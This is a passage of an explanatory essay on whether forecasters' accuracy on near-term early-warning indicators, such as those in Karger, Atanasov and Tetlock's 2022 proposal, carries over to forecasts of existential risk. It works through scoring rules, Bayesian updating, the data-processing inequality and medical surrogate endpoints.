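# Does accuracy on early-warning indicators carry over to long-run existential risk?

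## The claim that near-term accuracy carries over to long-run risk

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Suspected sources include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. There is no agreed way to measure the danger, so much of the debate about its size, and about which threat deserves the most money, depends on judgment. Informed people estimate the probability of an event such as extinction by 2100, and others decide how far to believe them.

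No one can score a forecast of long-run existential risk in time for the score to be useful. A government deciding this decade how much to spend on pandemic defences cannot wait until 2100 to learn which forecasters to trust. Waiting would not help much anyway, because if the catastrophe happens, no one will be left to score the forecasts. The only outcome anyone can record is that it did not happen, which barely distinguishes a forecaster who said 1 percent from one who said 0.01 percent.

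Some forecasting researchers therefore propose scoring people on early-warning indicators, which are checkable events, due within a year or a few years, that seem to change the probability of the distant outcome. They hope that people who predict the indicators well will also predict the distant risk well. Economist Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov of the research firm Pytho, and psychologist Philip Tetlock set out this reasoning at length in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022).

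### Marking a forecast

A probability forecast attaches a number to a well-defined event. A forecaster who uses only vague phrases can claim to have been right whatever happens, because each phrase covers a wide range of probabilities. In the talk *How Much Better Can We Get*, Tetlock (2016) listed ranges of 2 to 56 percent for "it could happen" and 22 to 89 percent for "a real possibility."

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and learning the answer. A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which the event occurred, and good forecasters tend to start from one. In Tetlock's example, if 55 percent of company mergers fail to meet expectations, a sensible forecaster starts at 55 percent and adjusts for the particular merger, while a careless one asks only whether the two firms look like a good fit. There are no past cases of human extinction to count, so forecasters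 have to borrow rates from loosely similar events, such as past pandemics or the extinction of other species.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what happens. If a well-calibrated person gives each of a hundred events a 90 percent chance, about ninety of them occur. But calibration alone is not enough. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, points out that someone who answers 50 percent to everything is never terribly wrong or terribly right.

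A proper score is a measure of accuracy that rewards forecasters for stating the probability they really believe. The two common ones are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. For a yes-or-no question, Karger and colleagues calculate both from *f*, the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Their Brier score is 2 × (1 − *f*)², which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Their logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of *f*, which runs from 0 (best) down to minus infinity.

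| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.00000002 | −0.0001 |
| 99% | 0.0002 | −0.01 |
| 90% | 0.02 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 1.62 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 1.96 | −4.61 |
| 0.01% | 2.00 | −9.21 |

Such scores reward honesty because a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. For example, if she believes an event has a 70 percent chance, reporting 70 percent gives her an expected Brier score of 0.42. Exaggerating to 90 percent or hedging to 50 percent gives her 0.50, which is worse.

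The bottom of the table shows why Karger and colleagues prefer logarithmic scoring for extreme risks. If an unlikely event happens, forecasters who gave it a 1 percent and a 0.01 percent chance get nearly the same Brier score but very different logarithmic scores. A forecaster who called the event impossible gets a Brier penalty of 2, which they can recover from, but an infinite logarithmic penalty.

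Neither rule separates the two forecasters by much when the event doesn't happen, as the top of the table shows. Their logarithmic scores differ by about 0.01. At that rate, it would take roughly 300 independent questions of the same kind, all ending in "no", for the record to favour the lower forecast by twenty to one, and we can't observe 300 independent civilisations.

Some scholars want scoring rules that penalize forecasters more for underestimating an existential risk than for overestimating it, because they consider underestimation a far worse mistake. Karger and colleagues disagree, because they think a score that rewarded exaggeration would damage the credibility of the exercise. They want forecasters to report what they believe and policy-makers to weigh the harms of the two errors afterwards.

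### The people with the best short-run record

Much of the appeal of trusting near-term scores comes from one large forecasting tournament. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran it over several years in the early 2010s, with questions on world events that would resolve fairly soon. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin. According to Edge's (2015) transcript of a class by Tetlock, IARPA had thought it ambitious to beat the plain average of the crowd by 20 percent in the first year and by 50 percent in the fourth. The project passed the fourth-year target in its first year. Thousands of people took part and made more than a million forecasts.

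Superforecasters are the roughly top 2 percent of forecasters, whom the project picked out for their accuracy. On the 0-to-2 Brier scale, where lower is better, Tetlock put them at about 0.14, typical forecasters at about 0.39 and random guessing at about 0.67. A forecaster who always gave about 74 percent to the outcome that happened would score 0.14, which is impressive on messy political questions but still some way from perfect.

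Superforecasters earned their reputation for accuracy on short horizons. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said that they were about as accurate 400 days out as regular forecasters were 80 days out. His slides from the following year give the second figure as 150 days and refer to superforecaster teams. The record stops not long after one year because the IARPA tournament did not ask about anything much further ahead. Tetlock added that in earlier tournaments with five-year questions, hardly anyone did appreciably better than chance, and those who did were no better than simple extrapolation.

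In 2022, the year 2100 was 78 years away, about seventy times further off than the longest of those horizons. The tournament record doesn't show whether skill at 400 days persists at 78 years, so the claim that it does needs further argument.

### The argument of 2022

Karger and colleagues start from a trade-off between rigor and relevance. A question about the next twelve months can have a precise, undisputed answer, but its bearing on human survival may be doubtful. A question about extinction by 2100 is directly relevant, but no one can score it for decades. Tetlock and two co-authors had encountered the same problem earlier. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, quote them as conceding that questions precise enough to be scored cannot be "big".

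The response is to ask a set of questions whose weaknesses offset one another, and Karger and colleagues do this in two ways. One is reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters predict one another's long-run forecasts and learn within days how well they did. The other is the question cluster, which involves the claim at issue here.

A cluster is a set of near-term questions chosen as indicators of the same distant outcome. Its designers want each question to correlate strongly with the outcome and only weakly with the other questions. The second requirement matters because indicators that largely repeat one another add little information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three indicators has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome. If the three are uncorrelated with one another, their average has a correlation of about 0.52 with the outcome. If they correlate with one another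 at 0.8, that figure falls to about 0.32, hardly better than a single indicator.

The simplest kind of cluster relies on informed observers' hunches about which events tend to precede others. It does not need the detailed model of the order of events that a conditional tree requires. A conditional tree is a branching set of forecasts that shows how each indicator would change the probability of the outcome.

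The worked example is a scenario that Karger and colleagues call the "4th Industrial Revolution": rapid advances in AI cause major dislocation in white-collar labour markets by about 2040. Their cluster has three early-warning signs, which experts nominated in 2015. Tetlock had shown a cluster under the same title in his 2016 talk, with five items:

- a match between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the company DeepMind, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016;
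- driverless Uber cars in Las Vegas in 2017;
- a contest between IBM's Watson system and the best medical diagnostician in 2017;
- a robotics industry worth more than 155 billion dollars in 2020;
- the automation of half of accounting jobs by 2020.

The first of these was settled before Tetlock gave the talk, since AlphaGo beat Lee four games to one in March 2016. The last did not happen, as no one had automated half of accounting jobs by the end of 2020. The other three are harder to score because their labels are so short. Tournament organizers would have to decide whether a car with a safety driver on board counts as driverless, whose estimate of the robotics market to use, and who the best diagnostician is.

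Even if a careful referee settled all of that, the cluster would still hold one clear yes and one clear no, and someone would have to decide how much each should change an estimate for 2040. A victory at Go may be good evidence about the pace of machine learning but weak evidence about office employment. The accounting question is much closer to the outcome, but its 2020 deadline may have been too early to be informative about 2040. Predicting all five answers correctly would not settle how much weight each deserves.

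In 2020, Page and colleagues described a more developed attempt called Foretell, a crowd-forecasting project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington that adapted Tetlock's proposal to scenarios for 2025. They wrote three scenarios about US-China relations and how the American AI industry might fare, broke each into drivers such as rising tension between the two countries, and found measurable quantities to represent each driver. About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students, had registered to forecast those quantities. The researchers then compared the crowd's forecast with a projection of the historical trend and divided the gap by the width of the projection's confidence interval, so that the same gap counted for more in a steady series than in an erratic one.

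For trade between the two countries in 2021, the crowd expected 505 billion dollars, 142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the interval's width of 156 billion gives a departure of 0.9. Averaging this with the departures for visas, public opinion and military incursions gives 0.6 for "tension". Giving trade half the weight and incursions a tenth raises it to 0.8. Page and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are open to choice, and they declined to combine the results into a single number per scenario. With so few measures, a second round of adding would magnify errors in the choice of measures and weights. However accurate the forecasts are, that choice still depends on the researchers' judgment.

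### Two routes inside one sentence

Karger and colleagues' central claim is that if tournament organisers do well at picking objective indicators one year out, in 2023, their predictions of existential risk for 2030 or 2040 will also be good, "especially once we know which forecasters got the early questions right" and what methods they used.

That sentence runs together two inferences that can succeed or fail separately.

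The indicator route treats an event as evidence about a later outcome. Once the result of an indicator is known, anyone who knows how it bears on the long-run risk can revise their estimate of that risk, whether or not they are a skilled forecaster. AlphaGo's win would have been evidence about AI progress even if nobody had predicted it, and a good forecast of the match in 2015 would only have provided some of that evidence early. The route does require a real connection between the indicator and the outcome, and a fair idea of how strong that connection is.

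The forecaster route treats a person's accuracy on near-term questions as a reason to give more weight to her forecasts about 2100. The near-term questions need not bear on the long-run outcome. Karger and colleagues use the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series as an example of an indicator that reveals nothing about AI catastrophe. A long run of good baseball forecasts would still show that a person handles probabilities with care, and that habit might help on other subjects. The forecaster route works only if skill carries over from one subject to another and from short horizons to long ones.

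Early-warning indicators are attractive partly because they seem to serve two purposes. A question about AI progress next year tests forecasters on the right subject, and its answer provides evidence about that subject. But it is easy to confuse how accurate forecasters are with how informative an indicator is. Forecasters can score very well on indicators that have no bearing on extinction, and every forecaster in the tournament can be wrong about a highly informative one.

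The wording of the 2022 claim makes the confusion easy, because it moves from *picking* indicators well to *forecasting* them well. As a claim about picking, it is nearly true by definition, because a well-picked indicator is one that helps predict the long-run risk. But nobody could tell in 2023 whether the indicators had been picked well. People could see how the indicators resolved and who had foreseen it, which is information about the forecasters. It would become clear only in 2030 or 2040, if ever, whether those events were precursors of anything.

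In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock said researchers were actively debating whether practice at judging poker hands makes people better calibrated about the weather or interest rates. The transfer seems modest to him, though he thinks calling it zero is too extreme, and he advises training people on judgments close to the ones that matter. That is a reason to prefer indicators drawn from the subject of the risk over general-knowledge quizzes. But those indicators still concern the next year, so his advice doesn't address whether accuracy carries over to longer horizons.

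### What the proposal leaves open

Soon after making their central claim, Karger and colleagues admit that "all this is hypothetical". They write that no one yet knows how fast the predictive links will fade. They also concede that they have no objective way to ensure that observers choose good indicators, so they rely on subjective judgment as much as the organisers of earlier tournaments did. Their target for a first success is correspondingly small. They aim to be 10 percent more accurate than existing public forecasting sites, a threshold they call arbitrary.

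Karger and colleagues estimate how fast accuracy fades over time, but their numbers are rough guesses, not findings. In their model, long-run accuracy equals short-run accuracy multiplied by a constant raised to the power of the square root of the number of years. They set the constant at 0.75 for forecasters whose only feedback comes from events, who would then keep about 40 percent of their short-run accuracy at ten years and about 13 percent at fifty. For forecasters under reciprocal scoring they assume 0.9, which leaves about 72 and 47 percent. The gap between the two guesses is large enough to decide whether such forecasting is worth much beyond 2040, and Karger and colleagues say that real tournaments will have to replace them with measured values. They also assume that accuracy will not fall to chance for forecasts out to 2040, which is part of what a sceptic would dispute.

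They suggest that organisers collect forecasts every year from 2022 for outcomes as far away as 2072. By 2025, organisers could see how quickly accuracy had declined over one to three years, and whether estimates for 2030 had changed more than the news justified. Bad results would give reason, well before 2030, to doubt the long-range forecasts. Good results would be weaker evidence in their favour, because accuracy over three years may not extend to thirty.

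Karger and colleagues would continue running tournaments even if the results were bad. They argue that policy-makers who can change course as new information arrives may not need long-range forecasts, and that a stream of good one-to-three-year forecasts could serve them nearly as well as a good forecast for 2050. They expect people who promptly revise their short-range beliefs to be more useful participants than visionaries with a long view. Tetlock made a similar proposal in 2015, calling for "rolling" early-warning indicators that organisers would renew each year. This more modest argument requires the danger to give warning early enough for a government to act, but it does not require near-term accuracy to carry over to forecasts for 2100.

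## What the inference assumes and how much one indicator can tell

The step from a good score on indicators to a trustworthy view of 2100 looks like a single inference, but several separate things have to be true for it to work. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Forecasters can predict the indicators better than simple baselines do.
2. The indicators bear on the target outcome, such as extinction by 2100.
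3. The link between indicator and outcome will still hold decades from now.
4. The skill that predicts the indicators is the skill that the distant question needs.
5. Action taken on the warning does not break the link.

The indicator route depends mainly on the premises about the link, and the forecaster route on the premises about skill.

### What would make each premise false

A baseline is a forecast that takes no judgment, such as repeating last year's figure or extending a trend. If a trend line predicts an indicator as well as the best forecaster does, her good score shows only that she followed the trend. Karger and colleagues plan to remind participants how often people have failed to beat simple extrapolation. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock says that experts struggle to do better than such rules on some kinds of question, though he rejects the conclusion that experts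 are useless. A good score therefore probably reflects judgment on only some indicators, and organisers would have to check each question. Very easy questions also make it hard to tell forecasters apart, because if everyone gives an event a 97 percent chance and it happens, everyone gets the same excellent score.

The link between an indicator and the outcome could be imaginary, or it could run in the opposite direction from the one people expect. Suppose two nuclear powers clash at sea and then back down. One observer concludes that war is closer than she thought, while another concludes that the safeguards work, so they revise their estimates in opposite directions. There is no record of past nuclear extinctions that could show which of them is right.

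A real link between an indicator and what it is meant to track can also weaken over time. Page and colleagues used trade between the United States and China as one sign of tension between them. If companies began sending their goods through third countries, recorded trade would fall even if tension stayed the same. An analyst could probably spot this and correct for it over one year, but over 78 years almost every indicator could change its meaning. Researchers in medicine and economics face the same difficulty whenever they use a surrogate, a short-term measure that stands in for a long-term outcome.

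Most indicator questions can be answered well by following the news, finding a sensible base rate and revising promptly, but to forecast extinction by 2100, people have to choose between, say, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent without any base rate. Karger and colleagues note that people give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and ignore them otherwise. Forecasters get no practice at avoiding this from questions with answers between 10 and 90 percent. Karger and colleagues propose training in simulated worlds, including exercises with probabilities below 1 percent, but add that a century of research has found it hard to get training to transfer even between subjects that differ only superficially. Short-run skill also doesn't seem to bring people to the same long-run answer. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues,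 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved specialists and superforecasters towards each other.

The premise about action is awkward because warnings are meant to make people act. If a small outbreak frightens governments into building vaccine factories, and the factories stop the next pandemic, the outbreak will look like a false alarm in the record, and the forecaster who treated it as a grave sign will look wrong.

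Karger and colleagues discuss a related problem with forecasts about policies. A steep carbon tax might be effective and still look useless, because governments would adopt it only once Florida was under water. They avoid this by asking forecasters to imagine that a policy takes effect immediately. For an indicator, the equivalent question is how large the risk would be if the event occurred and nobody responded. Forecasters can answer that question, but nobody can score their answers if people do respond.

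### What the result of one indicator is worth

Suppose for the moment that the link is real and lasts. Let X be the target outcome and A the indicator, and read the bar in P(X | A) as "given". Bayes' rule shows how to revise the probability of X after A has occurred:

P(X | A) = P(A | X) × P(X) / P(A)

The rule is easier to use with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

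odds of X after A = odds of X before × P(A | X) / P(A | not X)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable the indicator is in a world heading for the outcome than in one that is not. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

In an invented example, the indicator has a 25 percent chance of occurring. The risk of X is 5 percent if it occurs and 1 percent if it doesn't, so the overall risk is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.01, or 2 percent.

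| Result of the indicator | Probability of that result | Risk of X afterwards | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A occurs | 25% | 5% | 2.58 |
| A does not occur | 75% | 1% | 0.49 |

This is a generous case, since the risk is five times as high on one branch as on the other. One can measure how much a person learns about X from A by comparing her uncertainty about X before and after she finds out about A.

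One measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, it is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. A risk of 2 percent has an entropy of 0.141 bits. If A occurs, the risk rises to 5 percent, which is further from certainty, so entropy rises to 0.286 bits. If A does not occur, entropy falls to 0.081 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.132 bits. Learning for certain whether A occurs therefore removes, on average, about 0.009 bits, or 6.5 percent of the original uncertainty.

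The other measure is the squared error behind the Brier score. Someone who always answers 2 percent has an expected squared error of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. (On the 0-to-2 scale the Brier score is twice this.) Someone who knows how A turned out, and so answers 5 or 1 percent, has an expected squared error of 0.0193. This is 1.5 percent lower, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 between A and X.

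These figures are small mainly because X is rare and A is not. Suppose A were necessary for X, so that the risk was 8 percent with A and zero without it. Knowing whether A happens would then remove 29 percent of the uncertainty about X, measured in bits, but only 6 percent of the squared error. The correlation would be 0.25, the highest possible between an event with a 25 percent chance and one with a 2 percent chance.

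Choosing rarer and more dramatic indicators doesn't solve the problem, because those events are so unlikely to happen. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would change everyone's estimate of nuclear extinction, but Karger and colleagues put its probability below 0.00001. They give a much higher probability, between 0.01 and 0.10, to naval skirmishes in the South China Sea that kill a few people, which would change the extinction estimate very little.

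They recommend looking for something in between, and some hypothetical effects show why. Suppose the overall risk is still 2 percent, an attack with a chance of 0.00001 would raise it to 50 percent, and a skirmish with a 5 percent chance would raise it to 3 percent. Knowing in advance whether the attack will happen removes about 0.01 percent of the squared error in forecasting extinction, and knowing about the skirmish removes about 0.03 percent. The indicator with the 25 percent chance removes 1.5 percent, more than fifty times as much as the skirmish and more than a hundred times as much as the attack.

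A small gain in accuracy can still matter a great deal to a government. A fivefold difference in risk could justify a fivefold difference in spending, even if the outcome is unlikely either way. An indicator can even be useful in practice when it has no statistical value. Suppose that whenever A occurs, governments respond and reduce the risk on that branch from 5 percent to 1 percent. This halves the overall risk, from 2 percent to 1 percent. But the risk is now 1 percent whether or not A occurs, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and anyone who studies the record will find no connection between A and X.

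All of this arithmetic takes the 5 percent and the 1 percent as given, but nobody can measure them because there are no past extinctions to count. They are themselves long-run forecasts, as hard to check as the forecast they are supposed to improve. People can also disagree about them. An observer who puts the risk at 5 percent with A and 4 percent without it would expect learning about A to remove less than 0.05 percent of her squared error. Karger and colleagues' Evidence Ratio measures such opinions, since it rates an indicator by how far a panel's estimates diverge with and without it.

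### From the result to a forecast of the result

An indicator's result is known only after the indicator resolves. Until then, people must rely on a forecast of the result, which is less informative.

Suppose a forecaster faces many indicators like A. She assigns a 70 percent probability to a quarter of them and 10 percent to the rest, and she is perfectly calibrated. Her forecasts average 25 percent, which matches the base rate. Her expected Brier score is 0.24, a strong performance that is 36 percent better than the 0.375 expected from someone who says 25 percent every time.

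When she says 70 percent, the risk of X is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 percent, and when she says 10 percent, it is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 percent. A government that used her forecasts would do slightly better than one that always assumed 2 percent.

| What one knows | Uncertainty about X removed (bits) | Squared error removed | Correlation with X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her forecast of A | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.07 |
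| The result of A | 6.5% | 1.5% | 0.12 |
| The result of an indicator that is strictly necessary for X | 29% | 6% | 0.25 |

Her 36 percent improvement on the indicator yields an improvement of about half a percent on the outcome. A better forecaster would come closer to the score in the second row, but no forecaster of A could beat it.

That ceiling follows from a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. Mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable removes from the uncertainty about another, such as the 0.009 bits above. For variables *Y* and *Z* it is the sum, over all their possible values, of

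P(*y* and *z*) × log₂ [P(*y* and *z*) / (P(*y*) P(*z*))]

Write F for the forecast. If F is connected to X only through A, the inequality is

I(F; X) ≤ I(A; X)

Even if organisers average many forecasts, weight them by track record or correct them for overconfidence, they will learn no more about X than they would by waiting to see how A turns out.

The philosophers Roche and Shogenji, in *Dwindling Confirmation*, illustrate the inequality with an evolving population in which each state directly affects only the next one. The population's present state then gives more information, on average, about its recent past than about its remote past. The reasoning also works forwards. If events in 2027 affect 2100 only through the state of the world in 2030, and then in 2050, information can be lost at each stage and no later stage can restore it. The theorem doesn't determine how quickly information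 is lost, so researchers would have to measure that.

The data-processing inequality is about averages, but Roche and Shogenji prove a companion result about particular pieces of evidence. They consider a chain in which each item supports the next without guaranteeing it or being guaranteed by it, and affects later items only through the next. They show that the first item then supports each later item less than the one before, on all thirteen of the main measures of support in the philosophical literature. In the example, a forecast of 70 percent multiplies the probability of A by 2.8 but the probability of X by only 1.9.

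How steep the drop looks depends on how support is measured. One measure is the number of times the evidence multiplies a probability. Roche and Shogenji show that two links that each multiply it by about 100,000 can combine into a chain that multiplies it by about 1.01. This can happen when the evidence makes the middle event far more likely but still improbable. Another of their measures is the share of the remaining distance to certainty that the evidence covers. On that measure, the strength of the chain is the product of the strengths of its links. The forecast of 70 percent covers 60 percent of the distance to certainty about A, and the occurrence of A covers about 3 percent of the distance to certainty about X, so the forecast covers about 1.8 percent of the distance to certainty about X.

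### Why support does not pass automatically along a chain

In the example so far, the forecast is at least some evidence for X, because it is assumed to be connected to X only through A. Without that assumption, a forecast can be good evidence for A, and A can be good evidence for X, while the forecast is no evidence for X or is even evidence against it.

Correlations behave the same way. In *Who's Counting*, Paulos (2010) retells an example from Langford, Schwertman and Owens (2001). Among New York Yankees batters with more than 300 at-bats, those who hit more triples tended to have more base hits, and those with more base hits tended to hit more home runs. But those who hit more triples tended to hit fewer home runs. Few players had both the speed needed for triples and the power needed for home runs.

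Geometry explains how this can happen. Cook (2019), in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, treats variables as directions in space, with the correlation between two of them equal to the cosine of the angle between their directions. Let *a* be the correlation between the first and middle variables, *b* the correlation between the middle and last, and *c* the correlation from end to end. Then

*c* = *ab* + √(1 − *a*²) × √(1 − *b*²) × cos γ

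where γ is the angle at which the two arcs meet. Nothing in *a* and *b* fixes γ, and its cosine can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If each correlation is 0.71, each angle is about 45 degrees. Two turns of 45 degrees in the same direction make a right angle, and the correlation between the two ends is zero.

So the end-to-end correlation is certain to be positive only if *a* and *b* are positive and *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1. Langford and his co-authors gave this condition, and R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* also derives it. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, ask how strong the two links must be to guarantee a given correlation. To guarantee an end-to-end correlation of 0.5, two equal links would each have to be at least 0.87.

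Early-warning indicators fall far short of guaranteeing that forecasts correlate positively with X. In the example, forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with A, and A has a correlation of 0.12 with X. The squares of these correlations add up to about 0.38, but the guarantee requires a sum above 1. From these two correlations alone, the correlation between forecasts and X could be anywhere from −0.72 to 0.87. Even if an indicator were strictly necessary for X, forecasts would need a correlation of about 0.97 with it to guarantee a positive correlation with X.

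The same rule applies to the forecaster route. Suppose that people's accuracy on one-year questions had a correlation of 0.6 with their accuracy on five-year questions, and that their five-year accuracy had a correlation of 0.6 with their fifty-year accuracy. Both figures are invented, and both would be encouraging. The correlation between one-year and fifty-year accuracy could still be anywhere from −0.28 to 1, so researchers could not establish it by combining studies of shorter spans.

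These are worst cases, and the typical case is better. The LessWrong post *When is correlation transitive?* calls the condition for certainty "quite strict" but shows that positive correlations do tend to pass along a chain if the variables are in some sense generic. If γ is as likely to tilt one way as the other, the second term in the formula averages to zero, and the best guess for the correlation across the whole chain is the product *ab*. A commenter on the post points out that this estimate is useful only to someone who knows nothing beyond the two correlations. Anyone with some idea of what causes what can make a better estimate.

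That reader's rule of thumb is that when A correlates with B and B correlates with C, A often correlates with C if B transmits an effect between them or causes both, but not if A and C both influence B. Base hits are an example of the last case. Speed and power both produce hits, so each correlates with hits, but they don't correlate with each other.

Early-warning indicators can easily have this structure. Suppose organisers choose the number of reported outbreaks as an indicator of a catastrophic pandemic. Reports rise when dangerous germs spread, but also when health agencies test more people. A forecaster who follows testing budgets closely could predict the number of reports better than anyone else. Her forecasts would correlate with the indicator, and the indicator would correlate with the danger, but her forecasts would contain no information about the danger. If extra testing makes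 a catastrophe less likely, she would forecast the most reports in the safest years and still rank first for accuracy.

Philosophers have found the same gap in reasoning about evidence. They say that evidence supports a claim if it raises the claim's probability. Evidence can support one claim, and that claim can support a second, without the evidence supporting the second. Roche and Shogenji give an everyday example in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*. Learning that someone is an academic philosopher makes it more likely that she has a doctorate, and learning that someone has a doctorate makes it more likely that she is well paid. But learning that someone is an academic philosopher does not make it more likely that she is well paid.

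Roche's *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* gives an extreme example using playing cards. If a card is a heart, the probability that it is red rises from one half to 1. If a card is red, the probability that it is a diamond rises from one quarter to one half. But if a card is a heart, the probability that it is a diamond falls from one quarter to zero.

Support does pass along if the middle claim screens off the evidence from the conclusion. Shogenji (2003), in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support*, proved this. With F for the evidence, A for the middle claim and X for the conclusion, screening-off means that

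P(X | F and A) = P(X | A), and P(X | F and not A) = P(X | not A)

In other words, once it is settled whether A is true, F makes no further difference to X. Roche outlines the proof. Split the probability of X given F into the case where A is true and the case where it is false. Screening-off allows F to be dropped from the probability of X in both cases, so F matters only because it changes how likely each case is. After some rearranging,

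P(X | F) − P(X) = [P(X | A) − P(X)] × [P(A | F) − P(A)] / [1 − P(A)]

The expression is positive if both brackets in the numerator are positive. For a forecast of 70 percent, it equals 0.03 × 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.018, so the risk rises from 2 to 3.8 percent, as before. When screening-off holds for a yes-or-no indicator, the end-to-end correlation is also exactly *ab*, which here is 0.6 × 0.12, or about 0.07.

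The condition fails for hearts and diamonds, because knowing that a red card is a heart still changes the probability that it is a diamond. It also fails for the reported outbreaks, because even after the number of reports is public, it matters whether the forecaster expected a high number because of a new germ or a new testing budget.

Shogenji argued that screening-off usually holds when the evidence is someone's testimony and the middle claim is what that person testified to. Once we know whether a card is red, it no longer matters that a witness said it was. A forecast of A is much like testimony about A, so screening-off is a reasonable starting assumption for the indicator route.

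Shogenji also described an exception. Suppose that living in India makes it more likely that the Dalai Lama speaks Hindi. If he tells us in Hindi that he lives in India, his words are evidence that he speaks the language even if we already knew where he lives. Roche shows that support still carries over from the evidence to the conclusion in cases like this, because his weaker condition requires only that any further effect of the evidence on the conclusion not be negative.

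The forecaster route depends on an exception of this kind. If a good forecaster only knew about A in advance, we would learn nothing more about X from her forecasts once A had resolved. People who want to identify her and then ask her about 2100 are assuming that her success on A came from an understanding that also applies to X. Her score alone doesn't show whether it did. The forecaster who knew about the testing budgets and one who understood the germs could have identical scores, and organisers would have to read their reasons to tell them apart.

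### What several indicators add

One indicator removes little uncertainty, so the case for question clusters rests on combining many. In the best case, the indicators are connected with one another only through X, so their likelihood ratios multiply. If three such indicators have the same numbers as A and all three occur, the odds of X rise by a factor of 2.58³, about 17, and the risk goes from 2 percent to 26 percent. If none occurs, the risk falls to about 0.25 percent. Knowing all three results removes about 19 percent of the uncertainty in bits, nearly three times as much as knowing one, and about 7.6 percent of the squared error.

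In the worst case, the three indicators all describe the same event, so if one occurs, they all do. The risk is then 5 percent, the same as after a single indicator. An analyst who treated them as separate pieces of evidence and multiplied would get 26 percent.

Real clusters lie somewhere between these extremes. A plain average of the results gives a rough idea of where. It uses the information less efficiently than Bayes' rule does, but it needs only two numbers: the correlation *r* of each indicator with X, and the correlation ρ of the indicators with one another. For *k* indicators, the average removes a share of the squared error equal to

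*k r*² / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

With *r* at 0.12, as in the example, the shares are as follows.

| Number of indicators | Connected only through X (ρ about 0.015) | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 13% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 30 | 32% | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 7.7% | 3.1% |

Enough indicators would eventually answer the question if they were connected only through X. If they also share other causes, the gain cannot exceed *r*² / ρ, however many indicators the organisers add. Even at a correlation as low as 0.2, ten indicators provide most of the possible gain.

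Shared causes are hard to avoid in practice. In Tetlock's cluster on AI and white-collar work, the Go match, the driverless cars, the medical contest and the robotics market all depended on progress in machine learning and on investors' willingness to fund it. An investment boom would push all four up together. Karger and colleagues expect a cluster to be easier to predict than a single indicator because it is less noisy. They are likely right, but averaging removes only the noise that differs between indicators. The effect of a boom would remain, and the boom may have little to do with mass unemployment among accountants in 2040.

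Organisers can at least check for this problem. Most indicators have a history, so a statistician can estimate how strongly they have moved together, which is impossible for their correlation with extinction. Organisers can also ask forecasters to spell out the dependencies. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had experts arrange indicators as simplified Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of which events affect the probability of which others. In a conditional tree, a forecaster estimates the chance of a second indicator separately for the case where the first occurs and the case where it does not, so her estimates account for the overlap between them. However, each added indicator doubles the number of branches. Three indicators need eight estimates of the final risk, and ten need 1,024, most of them for combinations of events that have never occurred.

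## Short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes in medicine and economics

Karger and colleagues defend their reliance on short-run proxies partly by pointing to economics, where researchers use a "surrogate index" to estimate a policy's long-run effect from its early results. Doctors similarly judge a cancer treatment by tumour size before they know how long patients will live. In both fields, researchers eventually observe the final outcome and can check how well the surrogate predicted it.

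### A drug trial that went wrong

Heart-attack survivors who have many extra, irregular heartbeats are more likely to die than those who have few. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect those drugs to save lives. To test this, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned 1,498 heart-attack survivors with at least six extra beats an hour to a drug (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo.

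NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 among the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), after an average of ten months. The investigators had already stopped this part of the trial because of the excess deaths. Irregular heartbeats killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent.

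Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

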